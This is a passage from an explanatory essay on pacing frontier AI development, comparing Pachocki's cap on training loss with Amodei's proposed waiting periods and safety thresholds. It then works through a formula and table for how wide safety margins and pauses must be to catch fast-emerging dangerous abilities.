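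Anthropic said it preferred capability evaluations, according to thezvi, who complained that it had not named a concrete alternative metric. The disagreement is about what to limit. A capability test directly measures an ability people care about, but only if someone has thought to test for it. A limit on loss also covers abilities that nobody has named, though it doesn't measure any of them directly.

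Hindustan Times questioned whether Anthropic, now a publicly traded company, and developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. The cap would gradually lose its value if the leading companies observed it while others caught up.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants to limit the speed of development. In June 2026 he called for inspections of finished models before release, similar to aircraft certification, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His September essay proposed three broader steps. Companies would give evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

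His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. These rules would apply much earlier than a pre-release inspection, so they could catch dangers that arise inside a company.

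The waiting period doesn't require forecasting what a new model can do. If each generation has to wait 90 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most four generations a year, no matter how fast the AI systems work. A 60-day wait would allow at most six. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. That wait would allow up to 26 generations a year.

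A wait limits the number of generations but not how much each improves on the last. A developer could respond by making larger improvements in each generation, so that total progress stayed the same and the surprises were larger. Pachocki's limit, by contrast, caps how far pretraining can go but not how quickly developers get there. The two measures would work better together, and the safety thresholds in Amodei's outline suggest that he wants something like both.

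Neither man's case depends on capabilities being unpredictable in principle. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down, the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack, and extrapolates from both. If his forecasts are right, they justify slower development even if clear warning signs precede every new ability. Someone could reject the claim that emergence makes forecasting impossible and still support most of his plan.

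Much of the criticism concerns who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning that race. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Freedom Bunker reports his objections that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it, and that the rules would favour companies that can afford many lawyers.

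thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but doubts that they have enough force. A company that wanted to get around the required risk reports could probably write ones that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also finds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

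International agreement looks harder. Anthropic's rivals largely welcomed the September essay, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. But Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

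A smaller step is to prepare to slow down without deciding yet whether to do so. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the US and China work on guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Preparing early makes sense if warnings may be short, because a verification system could take longer to build than the warning allows. Little would be lost by preparing if the danger never arrived.

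### How large a surprise can wider margins absorb?

If surprises are bounded, developers may need only wider margins and more frequent tests. What matters is how much effective compute grows between the point where an ability is strong enough to set off an alarm and the point where it becomes dangerous. Call this factor W. A developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor I, its effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and the safeguard takes s years to build. In the worst case, the ability reaches the alarm level just after a test and goes unnoticed until the next one. The safeguard is then ready in time only if

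W ≥ I · G^s

The table gives the smallest W that is safe if the developer tests at every doubling of effective compute.

| Time to build the safeguard | Needed W at ninefold yearly growth | Needed W at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 | 18 |
| 1 year | 18 | 162 |

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% over a roughly thirteenfold increase in compute. Suppose a dangerous ability improved as quickly with compute, and developers started building a safeguard when it reached 8%. If the safeguard took six months to build, it would be ready before the ability reached 80% if compute grew ninefold in those months, but not if it grew 81-fold.

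A commitment to pause changes the calculation more than a better forecast would. If the developer stops as soon as the alarm goes off, the time needed for the safeguard no longer matters and the condition becomes W ≥ I, so W only has to be at least 2 here. The pause has to cover post-training and internal use as well as pretraining, because a new method worth 20 times as much training compute could move a model across most of the gaps in the table at once.

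Some abilities might rise too fast even for this. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that in-context learning emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so another change could plausibly alter a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. In-context learning emerged early in training, not between finished models, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a useful ability can develop over a narrow range of compute.

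Past experience can't establish the bound very firmly. Suppose researchers studied 30 abilities and none rose faster than the bound allows. Even if those abilities were a random sample, up to about 10% of all abilities could still rise faster, at the 95% confidence level. The sample also wouldn't be random, because researchers can study only abilities they know about.

A developer that can't rely on the bound can set its alarm lower, but more models will then trigger it. Once every new model does, the developer has to apply the safeguards every time, whatever capabilities it expected. This is a different approach, not just a more cautious one, because the protection no longer depends on the forecast. It is practical for containment, which may add only weeks, but much less so for a pause in training.

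A safety margin doesn't help with an ability that nobody tests for, because there is no test result to trigger a warning. People then have to rely on protections already in place.
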